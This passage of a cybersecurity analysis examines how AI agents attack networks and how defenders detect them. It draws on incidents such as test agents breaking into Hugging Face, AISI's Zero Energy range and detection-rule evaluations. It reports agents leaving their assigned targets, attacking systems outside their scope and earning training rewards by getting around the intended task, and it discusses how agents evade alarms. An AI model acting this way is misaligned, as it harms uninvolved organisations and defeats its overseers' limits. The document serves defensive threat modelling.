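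The agents' looser idea of the task therefore determined which routes counted as valid, and a long search made the agents more likely to take them. OpenAI's training may have encouraged both. When the company reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by getting around the intended task, and that it did so more often as training went on.

The agents' limits also weren't always clear. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents listed the systems the model could attack, and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. Human professionals would usually understand such limits without being told. Writing down the scope helps only if the agent treats it as binding, and the agent in *Beyond Automation* did not always do so.

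Why agents leave their assigned target matters to the people who build and instruct them, because the reason affects the remedy. It made little difference to Hugging Face, which the agents targeted only as a possible source of something useful for their test.

### What the incident records leave out

These incidents are few, and most became known because companies had unusually complete records of their own tests. A criminal's agent would leave less evidence, especially of its reasoning. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, which suggests that such behaviour was rare in its testing. But many of those records came from activities that gave the agent no reason to attack anything.

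The autonomous incidents also took place under unusual conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off or reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI mentioned this in its first statement about Hugging Face, and its later results with the commercial harness show how much such conditions can matter. The incidents therefore don't show how often ordinary agents would behave this way, but they are still relevant to real attacks because an attacker could also remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download and modify.

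Each organisation also had some control over the evidence about itself. OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigation would cover, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could redact non-public information. METR judged that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. But METR had only six days on site and had to use AI models to read most of the records. It didn't check how far the agents had got into Hugging Face.

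The accounts can differ even on whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI writes that the group of agents "successfully completed its objectives". Although the intrusion succeeded, METR found that the agents never discovered the general method of cheating they wanted during the period it studied.

No human team attacked Hugging Face from the same starting point or with the same goal. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its first three incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same unsolvable exercise on a closed copy of the internet, with equal time and no hint about whether outside systems were allowed, though the people would probably still suspect that the researchers were watching.

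## Whether existing detection catches AI agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had access to its production systems from 11 to 13 July before the company shut them out. Whether another company would notice such an intruder sooner depends partly on what triggers its alarms.

### Three kinds of alarm

Signature matching compares activity with a list of traces that earlier attackers left, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or an internet address that a criminal group has used. In the six-machine office, it might raise an alarm when the salesperson's laptop contacts a listed address. It misses anything that isn't on the list yet, so it is less effective against new techniques and against attacks that vary from one attempt to the next. The agents that Wiz Research and Irregular tested often wrote their own scripts, and a script written for one target won't have a known fingerprint.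 *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in security, lists frequent false positives and slow reactions to 0-days among the weaknesses of defences based on signatures and fixed thresholds.

Signature matching works better against an agent that repeats itself. If fifty runs use the same tool from the same address, defenders can use a report from the first victim to protect the other targets.

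Behaviour rules detect techniques, regardless of who uses them. For example, website software rarely needs to open a command line, so a rule can raise an alarm whenever a web server does so. This works even if the attacker got in through an unknown flaw, because the rule detects what the attacker does next. A new technique evades the rule only if its effects are also unfamiliar. An unusual order of steps can evade a rule that requires several actions in a particular sequence. Speed, variety and disregard for boundaries have little effect on whether a single rule matches.

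An agent that searches broadly gives detection rules more chances to match. Suppose the office's rules catch one attacker action in 1,000. A person who reaches the payroll database in 100 actions has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of setting off an alarm, while an agent that takes 5,000 actions has a 99.3% chance. These figures assume that each action has the same independent chance of being caught. Repeating one undetectable action 5,000 times wouldn't make an alarm more likely. The defender also needs time to react. At one action every 11 seconds, the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion on its busiest day, the first alarm would come after about three hours on average.

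Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each account or machine and flags departures from it. The salesperson's laptop usually contacts only the file server and the login server, so trying to reach every machine in the office within a minute stands out. An agent should be easier to detect when it tries many paths, moves quickly or makes attempts in parallel. If the office monitors outgoing connections, it should also be easier to detect an agent that ignores boundaries and tries to log in to the payslip printer's servers, because office machines rarely have a reason to do that. An agent is hardest to detect when it behaves like the employee whose account it has stolen, for instance by opening one shared folder at a human pace.

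However, employees use agents too, which is changing what counts as normal activity. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. At that rate of increase, a team that had 100 such alerts in February had 785 in June, of which about 46 were genuine risks if those shares apply to June. An employee's coding agent that reads hundreds of files in a minute can look much like an intruder's agent. If the company responds by loosening its alarms for AI tools, attacking agents also become harder to detect. Decoys may produce more false alarms too, because an employee's agent might open one even though the employee would have no reason to.

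### How Hugging Face noticed the intruders

Hugging Face says it discovered the intrusion through anomaly detection. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data, and several of these signals, taken together, revealed the intrusion.

By then the agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to noze, the last recovered action came on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face didn't give the time of the first alert in its disclosure, so the delay could have come from the software, the responders, or both. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend response was too slow.

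Human intruders would also benefit from an unattended weekend, but these agents had needed only about half a day to gain wide administrative access.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack. They built a timeline from the recorded actions, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again.

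The speed of the investigation shows little about how quickly a company can detect an agent, because Hugging Face worked from the agents' own logs, which a defender wouldn't normally have during an attack.

### Whether ordinary rules would have been enough

Elastic, a security software company, argues that existing behaviour rules already cover an intrusion like this one. "The path was familiar", its researchers write, and they match each stage to rules that the company already offers. They recommend watching for four consequences in particular:

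- A program that handles data or web requests starts a command line or downloads something.
- A program collects passwords or other credentials.
- Somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A new or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination.

A rule that detects any of these works the same way whether the intruder is a person or an agent. Elastic considers such rules harder to evade than rules that require a sequence of actions. It also expects lists of known addresses to help little in a case like this, because the agents kept moving their control channel between ordinary public web services.

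The argument is convincing about the techniques. The agents used previously unreported flaws, but then had to run programs, collect credentials and send data somewhere, as human intruders do. They also failed often, which gives defenders early warnings. For example, a list of permitted addresses blocked some of their first attempts on the dataset system before they switched to another method.

Elastic's mapping is much weaker evidence that the rules would have caught the agents in time. The company sells these rules, and its researchers chose them after Hugging Face published what happened. With several dozen rules to choose from, they could probably have found matches for most intrusions in hindsight. Elastic did replay the attack, but it used mock data, to demonstrate how its software combines scattered alerts into one account of an attack. It says it doesn't claim to cover every variant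 the agents tried, or harnesses designed to evade its rules.

Some of the rules also monitor AI tools that run on a company's own machines. The intruders at Hugging Face ran elsewhere and sent in instructions, so those rules would probably have detected little.

A proper test would take the original records, mixed with an ordinary week's activity at Hugging Face, and run them through the rules as they stood on 9 July. It would measure the time to the first alert and the number of false alarms. It would also check whether analysts could find the important alerts, because an intruder that makes thousands of attempts is easy to notice but can be hard to follow. To address this, Elastic has a language model group the alerts.

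Hugging Face's responders also noticed signs that the intruder wasn't a careful human. It repeated actions that had already succeeded, which Elastic attributes to agents working in parallel or losing track of earlier steps. It followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands, and its searches contained references to benchmark tasks. Elastic recommends using such signs as context for other alerts and not blocking activity based on them alone. That seems right, since people also mistype commands and a criminal's agent would have no reason to mention a benchmark.

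### What the NCSC has seen

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also judged that the weaknesses exploited in recent attacks weren't new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 24 November 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed the rise since September. Attackers were combining agent frameworks, above all ARTEX, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with human attackers who don't have these tools, the frameworks worked faster and more persistently, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

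Much of that judgement concerns prevention rather than detection. If the office administrator deletes the stray password, no attacker can use it, whether or not an alarm would have gone off. The NCSC worries that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up within minutes.

The agency considers current frameworks noisy and so easy to spot, but warns that future ones may emphasise stealth more. The noise is therefore partly a design choice, as it was for the planners that minimised time without accounting for the risk of an alert. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has also warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

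The NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and people are more likely to notice noisy ones. A quiet intrusion by an agent may be missing from its evidence or misclassified as a human attack. Its judgement is good evidence that many current AI-assisted attacks are noisy and familiar, but it can't show how many quiet ones there are.

### The Zero Energy range

In laboratory tests, the strongest models can do more than exploit old weaknesses. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that two OpenAI models beat its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It was only in April that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

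| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 12 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's remaining run. The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

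AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the fictional company's research division, but gave them no further guidance. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. This matters for detection because signature matching is unlikely to recognise a tool that a model has just written, and behaviour rules may miss a new technique if its consequences are unfamiliar.

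However, several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated endpoint protection, which is software that watches individual machines for malicious activity, was running. But there was no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones.
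- AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well with the range's virtual machines.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But it lacked the outdated systems that make many real networks easier to attack, and AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

Success on this range is weak evidence of evasion, because a run counted as solved once the model had the administrator's credential, however many alerts it had caused. The models faced no response if they were noisy, so they had no need to be quiet. Automated endpoint protection alone didn't stop either model in any completed run. But 15.4 hours is long enough that a security team reacting to an early alert might have locked the intruder out. The router mistake also let the models skip the outer machines, where a defender might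 have had the first chance to notice them.

AISI acknowledged the same limitation in April. Its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for triggering alerts, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It planned to add endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but still no incident response.

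The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to the Zero Energy result, a week after it had found nothing novel in real attacks. These judgements are compatible because the November finding described attackers who mostly used cheap or resold models, while the December result came from two of the strongest models available with their safeguards off.

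### Tests with working alarms

AISI has also run agents against working detection systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the cloud platform AISI's researchers use, with identical detection systems but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to gain higher privileges, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. The most capable models combined several flaws to move through the system. One found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

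A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour as anomalous. This included unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

These results fit the expectation that persistence makes an agent easier to catch with anomaly detection. They also suggest that not every commercial alarm will notice a noisy agent. The basic system may have failed because the agents were exploiting mistakes in the platform's configuration, which could have made many of their actions look like permitted use.

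The exercise was mainly a search for weaknesses, and AISI doesn't report how many alerts there were, how soon they came, or whether they would have led anyone to the five-step route. A security researcher also directed a model by hand, approving each action, and found the same underlying mistake. AISI doesn't report how the alerts from the researcher's attempts compared with those from the autonomous agents, which would have given a partial human comparison.

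Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures evasion more directly, using 22 short, well-defined tasks in attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, so it probably succeeded at some of the evasion tasks. Staying unnoticed through a 15-hour attack is likely to be much harder, because one mistake among thousands of actions may raise an alarm.

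Other researchers have set attacking agents against defending agents on cyber ranges, and the outcome depended heavily on the network. These experiments had no human attackers, so they can't show whether people would have been easier or harder to catch than agents.

Commercial detection products are also becoming harder to test. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, explain that leading endpoint products used to follow rules the customer configured, but now contain AI components that make their own decisions. A product's response to the same attack may therefore change from one test to the next. A fair comparison of human and AI attackers would need to test both against the product in the same period, and repeat the attacks enough times to separate differences between the attackers from changes in the product.

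No published test from 2026 appears to have set current agents and a control group of skilled people against the same working alarms and recorded how many alerts each group raised and how long defenders took to notice them. The closest comparison is Holm and Reuben's 2024 study of analysts facing human teams and Lore, but Lore isn't an LLM agent. The Stanford study did put people and LLM agents on the same live network, but not against its normal defences.

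Cost is one likely reason for the gap. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

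## How defenders can adjust their threat models

Defenders have to plan for AI attackers although nobody has yet tested agents and skilled people against the same working alarms. Britain's NCSC now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warn that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, but they don't specify which assumptions.

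### Six assumptions about human attackers

Most threat models contain judgements about what an attacker would bother to do, often recorded only as a low likelihood score. The table shows how six of these judgements might look in the threat model for the six-machine office, and how well the evidence supports changing them.

| Assumption | Old entry | Revised entry | Support for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
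| Effort is scarce | We're too small to be worth a skilled attacker's week | An attacker can afford a long attempt on us | Strong |
| Attackers skip tedious routes | Nobody will read years of backups to find one password | Any password an intruder could read counts as found | Strong |
| Attackers rarely combine minor weaknesses | Three minor faults are three minor risks | We score the route the three faults form together | Moderate |
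| Skill limits who can attack | Only an organised group could do this | A novice with an agent can use known flaws | Strong for unpatched systems, weaker for hardened ones |
| Attackers pause | Weekend alerts can wait until Monday | Somebody can cut off access at any hour | Moderate |
| Attackers want something valuable | The web server holds nothing worth stealing | Still true of most attackers, but a stray agent might use it as a stepping stone | Weak for most companies |

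Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has limited the strategic results of cyber operations more than anything else, and that AI eases this shortage. The available cost figures support this. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Wiz Research and Irregular list a bounty, the reward a company pays for reporting a flaw, for seven of the nine practice sites that their agents solved. The bounties ranged from $2,000 to $27,500, while each success cost $10 or less. A bounty reflects a flaw's value to the company more than the hours spent finding it, and the $10 leaves out the cost of building the agent and adapting it to a target. But even if the search cost a hundred times as much, it would cost less than the smallest of these bounties.

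Defenders can no longer rely on a route being too tedious to attack, but they also shouldn't assume that an agent has tried every route. Agents got into the old Dell controller at Stanford after human testers had given up on it, and the NCSC describes current attack frameworks as exhaustive. But none of the agents on the practice sites looked in the company's public code history.

Agents can combine weaknesses, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so more often than a good human tester. AISI's agents found a five-step route through a copy of its cloud platform. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), quoted in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, says models such as GPT-5.5 can link many tasks into a complete intrusion. At Stanford, however, the best human testers combined weaknesses more readily than ARTEMIS did.

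To score combinations of minor faults, a defender can list what each fault would give an attacker and check whether another fault requires exactly that. A planner matches effects to preconditions in the same way. Almost everything can end up looking reachable, as it did when MulVAL had complete data, but the defender can make the list usable by keeping only the chains that lead to something important, such as the payroll database.

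Assumptions about attackers' skill have changed most for systems with known flaws. Unskilled attackers used to depend on code from more skilled people, but a coding agent can now write and run it for them. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also predicts that more people will try to attack systems but adds that human capability still matters. A threat model that sorts attackers into novices, criminals and states should therefore assume that all three can exploit known flaws, but that for now only the more capable groups can attack hardened networks.

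That may not last long. Open models, which anyone can download, have been four to six months behind the best models, so the NCSC expects them to reach capabilities comparable to those on Zero Energy during 2027. ASD considers it "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors will lag by many months. If a company reviews its threat model once a year, the whole change could happen between reviews.

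Agents don't need sleep, although some operators will slow them down to avoid notice. If GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run had started at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it would have finished before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and the fastest run would have finished before midnight. Attacks on well-defended companies would probably take longer, but defenders still need to know who can disconnect a machine on a weekend.

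Defenders have the least reason to change their assumption about attackers' motives. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, which fits the campaigns that people directed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a goal no ordinary criminal would have, but they were in a test with reduced safeguards. Most companies therefore need to add only a short entry about stray agents to their threat models. A company that hosts software packages, test data or other people's accounts should take the risk more seriously, because an agent working on an unrelated task might find those useful.

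### Re-scoring an unlikely route

On the route through the office's web server, the attacker uses the old flaw, gets to the file server and searches the backups for the database password. Suppose the old threat model assumed one human attacker, who would complete this route 10% of the time because most people would give up searching the backups. The office calls anything below 20% unlikely and anything above 60% likely.

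Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, which was the low end of the range on three of the practice sites. Five independent runs would all fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. Wiz Research and Irregular put the cost of a run at around $2, so five would cost about $10. A route that would probably fail in a single run is therefore likely to work at least once in five.

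Repetition also gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. For illustration, if the office had a 10% chance of noticing each run, it would notice at least one of the five about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). But Wiz Research and Irregular thought so few repeats were unlikely to raise an alarm.

The value of noticing depends on the response. Suppose the office shuts the attacker out permanently during the first run it notices, before that run can succeed. Each run then has a 10% chance of ending the attack, a 27% chance of succeeding unnoticed (0.9 × 0.3) and a 63% chance of failing unnoticed, after which the attacker tries again. The chance of success within five runs is

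0.27 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + 0.63⁴) ≈ 66%.

If the office noticed half of all runs and responded just as quickly, the figure would fall to 23%. If it noticed half but read the alerts a week later, the figure would stay at 83%.

These figures assume somebody attacks. For a yearly score, the office also has to estimate how likely that is. If there is a 5% chance that anyone tries this route in a given year, the yearly risk rises from 0.5% with the human attacker to about 4% with the agent. If cheap agents also raise the chance of an attempt to 20%, the yearly risk is about 17%.

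### When repeated runs make the same mistake

The 83% depends on the runs being independent. An agent might average 30% because it has a 30% chance on every network, or because it always succeeds on 30% of networks and never on the rest. In the second case, five runs are no more likely to produce a success than one. Something between these two cases is more realistic. If the agent has a 60% chance on half of all networks and no chance on the other half, it still averages 30%, but at least one of five runs succeeds about 49% of the time.

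In the tests behind the example, all three models failed on the same site in every run. Neither more attempts nor switching between those models would have helped. On Zero Energy, an attacker would also have gained much more from a newer model than from repeating failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Copies of one model tend to choose similar attack paths, so the figure that assumes independent runs is usually too high for attackers who run the same agent again. The office's 41% chance of noticing has the same problem. An alarm that misses the agent's activity in the first run will probably miss it in the other four, and if the outcome is the same in all five runs, the chance stays at 10%.

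Repeated runs can also build on each other, as when one model in RAND's retest continued from another's progress. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could exploit partly patched systems or unresolved incidents faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. If the office removes an intruder's software but leaves a stolen account active, the next agent can start from that account. It would also be harder to establish who did what.

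Finally, the success rate can change between versions of a model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the rate did double to 60%, at least one of five independent runs would succeed about 99% of the time. Any success rate in a threat model should include the AI model's name and the date.

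The office could record a range of 30% to 83% for the web-server route. The low end assumes that repeated attempts add nothing, and the high end assumes that they are independent. Even 30% is too high to call the route unlikely, so the office doesn't need the exact figure before acting.

### Measures with the best support

The simplest response is to change the stray password and delete every copy of it, which makes that estimate irrelevant. This closes the two of the office's three routes that depend on the password, whoever the attacker is. It is the best-supported measure because it doesn't require the defender to predict how an agent searches.

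The NCSC's December advice applies the same idea first to internet-facing systems. A company should take offline any that don't need to be online. For the rest, it should ask whether it knows what is exposed, maintains it quickly enough, can detect suspicious activity, and can isolate and recover the systems. If it can't scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, it should plan to replace or remove that system and meanwhile assume that an intruder may already be inside.

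It is less certain how well hardening can stop the strongest models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The same model later beat Zero Energy, although that network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. Removing weaknesses almost certainly makes attacks harder, but companies that do so still need to limit the damage from any that succeed.

The office's remaining route goes from the salesperson's laptop through the administrator's laptop to the login server. The administrator could manage the login server only from a privileged access workstation, a separate machine that is never used for email or browsing. The UK's NCSC recommends these workstations for higher-risk environments, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for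 cyber defence* (2026) also suggests dividing networks into segments, disabling unused accounts and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

These controls limit what an attacker can reach with one stolen credential. The evidence for them comes mostly from recorded intrusions, such as the one at Hugging Face, where the agents spent a day exploring the internal network with stolen credentials. Such intrusions make it plausible that the controls would help against both agents and people, but defenders can't tell from them how much each control would reduce an agent's chance of success.

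Good evidence supports faster response as a general aim. As the office example shows, an alert does little good if nobody acts on it until the attack is over. Irregular's results suggest that attacks will still trigger alerts. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its average on evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. The NCSC also expects attacks by the newest models on company networks to be detectable.

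The NCSC wants companies to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. New Zealand's agency is more cautious and suggests that leaders ask how their patching process would cope with more frequent patching.

Tests should use both agents and people, because in the comparisons so far each group found weaknesses that the other missed. The British government is using AI to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. In *Frontier AI* (2026), NCSC New Zealand advises that experienced staff guide the AI and check its results, and that companies fix the cause of a whole class of flaws instead of one instance at a time. A sensible test for the office might use two different models and one human tester, since three runs of the same model could all miss the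 same route.

Decoys can be a cheap way to detect both human attackers and AI agents, as long as the office investigates every use of a decoy, such as a fake database password in the shared folder. Keeping an agent busy takes a more responsive decoy, which the office would have to retest against each new model, so a small company should probably use decoys only as alarms.

### What the official advice rests on

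National agencies largely recommend what they recommended before. The Five Eyes statement recommends reducing exposure, patching faster, dealing with old systems, tightening access and preparing for incidents, and the agencies call these five actions "not new". techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the British government recommends the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones.

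The agencies have direct evidence for some of this. The NCSC based its November advice on incidents that organisations had reported, and its December advice drew on the Zero Energy tests. This evidence supports the choice of measures, particularly removing known weaknesses.

The forecasts rely more on judgement. In early November, Martin (2026) reported a warning from the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Officials pointed to the number of flaws that software makers were fixing, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This gives the forecast some support, although the rise could partly be due to existing attackers starting to use AI.

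In December, the NCSC wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It also warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. No published test has measured that proportion or shown that patching within hours is the right deadline for a particular company.

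Defenders outside government have to take the NCSC's conclusions partly on trust, because its formal assessments, such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. The agency may have good evidence that it can't publish. The Five Eyes statement is a three-page appeal to business leaders and contains no cases or measurements for readers to check.

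### Whether AI attackers need their own category

Security specialists disagree about whether a threat model should treat AI agents as a new kind of attacker or give existing attackers higher scores for speed and volume.

The official view leans towards raising the risk scores of known attack routes rather than adding new routes. Horne says the risk is rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. GCHQ's view in the BCS interview is that AI lets attackers move "faster, not necessarily smarter". If they are right, defenders can keep their current list of routes, change only the estimates, and go on using ATT&CK.

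*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents a formal way to do this. It describes the steps of an attack with ATT&CK and uses a network of linked probabilities to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. It then uses AI models' benchmark results to estimate how much those probabilities should change. The estimates come partly from a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers.

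A benchmark score may be a poor guide to the route an agent takes through a network. On Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the method, GPT-5 scored almost the same in ARTEMIS and CyAgent. On Stanford's network, it scored nearly three times as many points in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. A defender who adjusted a threat model's estimates by the Cybench score alone would have treated those two attackers as equals.

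The case for treating AI agents as a separate category of attacker is that they differ from people in more than speed and volume. Fifty copies of one agent, unlike fifty people, may all fail for the same reason. A warning that deters a person may have no effect on an agent. An agent may also pursue a goal that would make no sense for a criminal and attack an organisation no human attacker would have chosen for that purpose. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about how it will behave, which makes its risks harder to assess.

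OpenAI already treats some of these capabilities as a separate level of risk. A model reaches the company's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. But OpenAI uses this threshold to decide what precautions a model needs, and defenders can't tell from it which routes an attacker with that model would take.

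Most entries in a threat model need only higher estimates. A criminal who uses ARTEX to steal a payroll database has the same goal as one who doesn't, and the office's three routes don't change. A separate category makes sense for agents that operate without human direction, including the company's own agents, because their goals and limits may differ from anything in the existing list. Adding this category could be a small change. For each attacker, the office could record who chose the goal, how many attempts can run at once, how alike those attempts are likely to be, and what would make the attacker stop. These questions also apply to people, so the office wouldn't need to know in advance which kind of attacker it was facing.

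### The costs of over-adjusting

If the office scores every route as likely because an agent might find it, the scores no longer help it decide what to fix first. It could spend its budget defending against an elaborate attack through the login server and leave the stray password where it is.

Rapid patching can also cause damage. If a company installed 200 updates a year without testing them and one in 100 broke something important, it would have about two serious failures a year. That may be acceptable for a public website, which the company can restore from a backup, but not for equipment that controls a chemical process. The NCSC recommends updating by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems.

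Testing with AI creates risks and extra work. An agent can disrupt the systems it tests, and a commercial AI service may receive the company's source code or other sensitive information. New Zealand's agency therefore recommends limiting what the agent can access and, ideally, confining it to a test environment. A small security team could also spend more time sorting through the agent's false positives than making repairs.

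The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender's agent can stop a company from working by wrongly disabling 50 accounts, whereas an attacker whose agent makes 50 bad guesses may lose only a few dollars. An office could let software isolate one laptop automatically but require a person's approval to shut down the login server.

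A company can also focus so much on agents that it neglects people. In the office example, two of the three routes began when a salesperson typed a password into a fake login page. If the company moved its whole training budget into decoys designed for agents, that page would work as well as before, whether a human attacker built it or an agent built it on someone's instructions.
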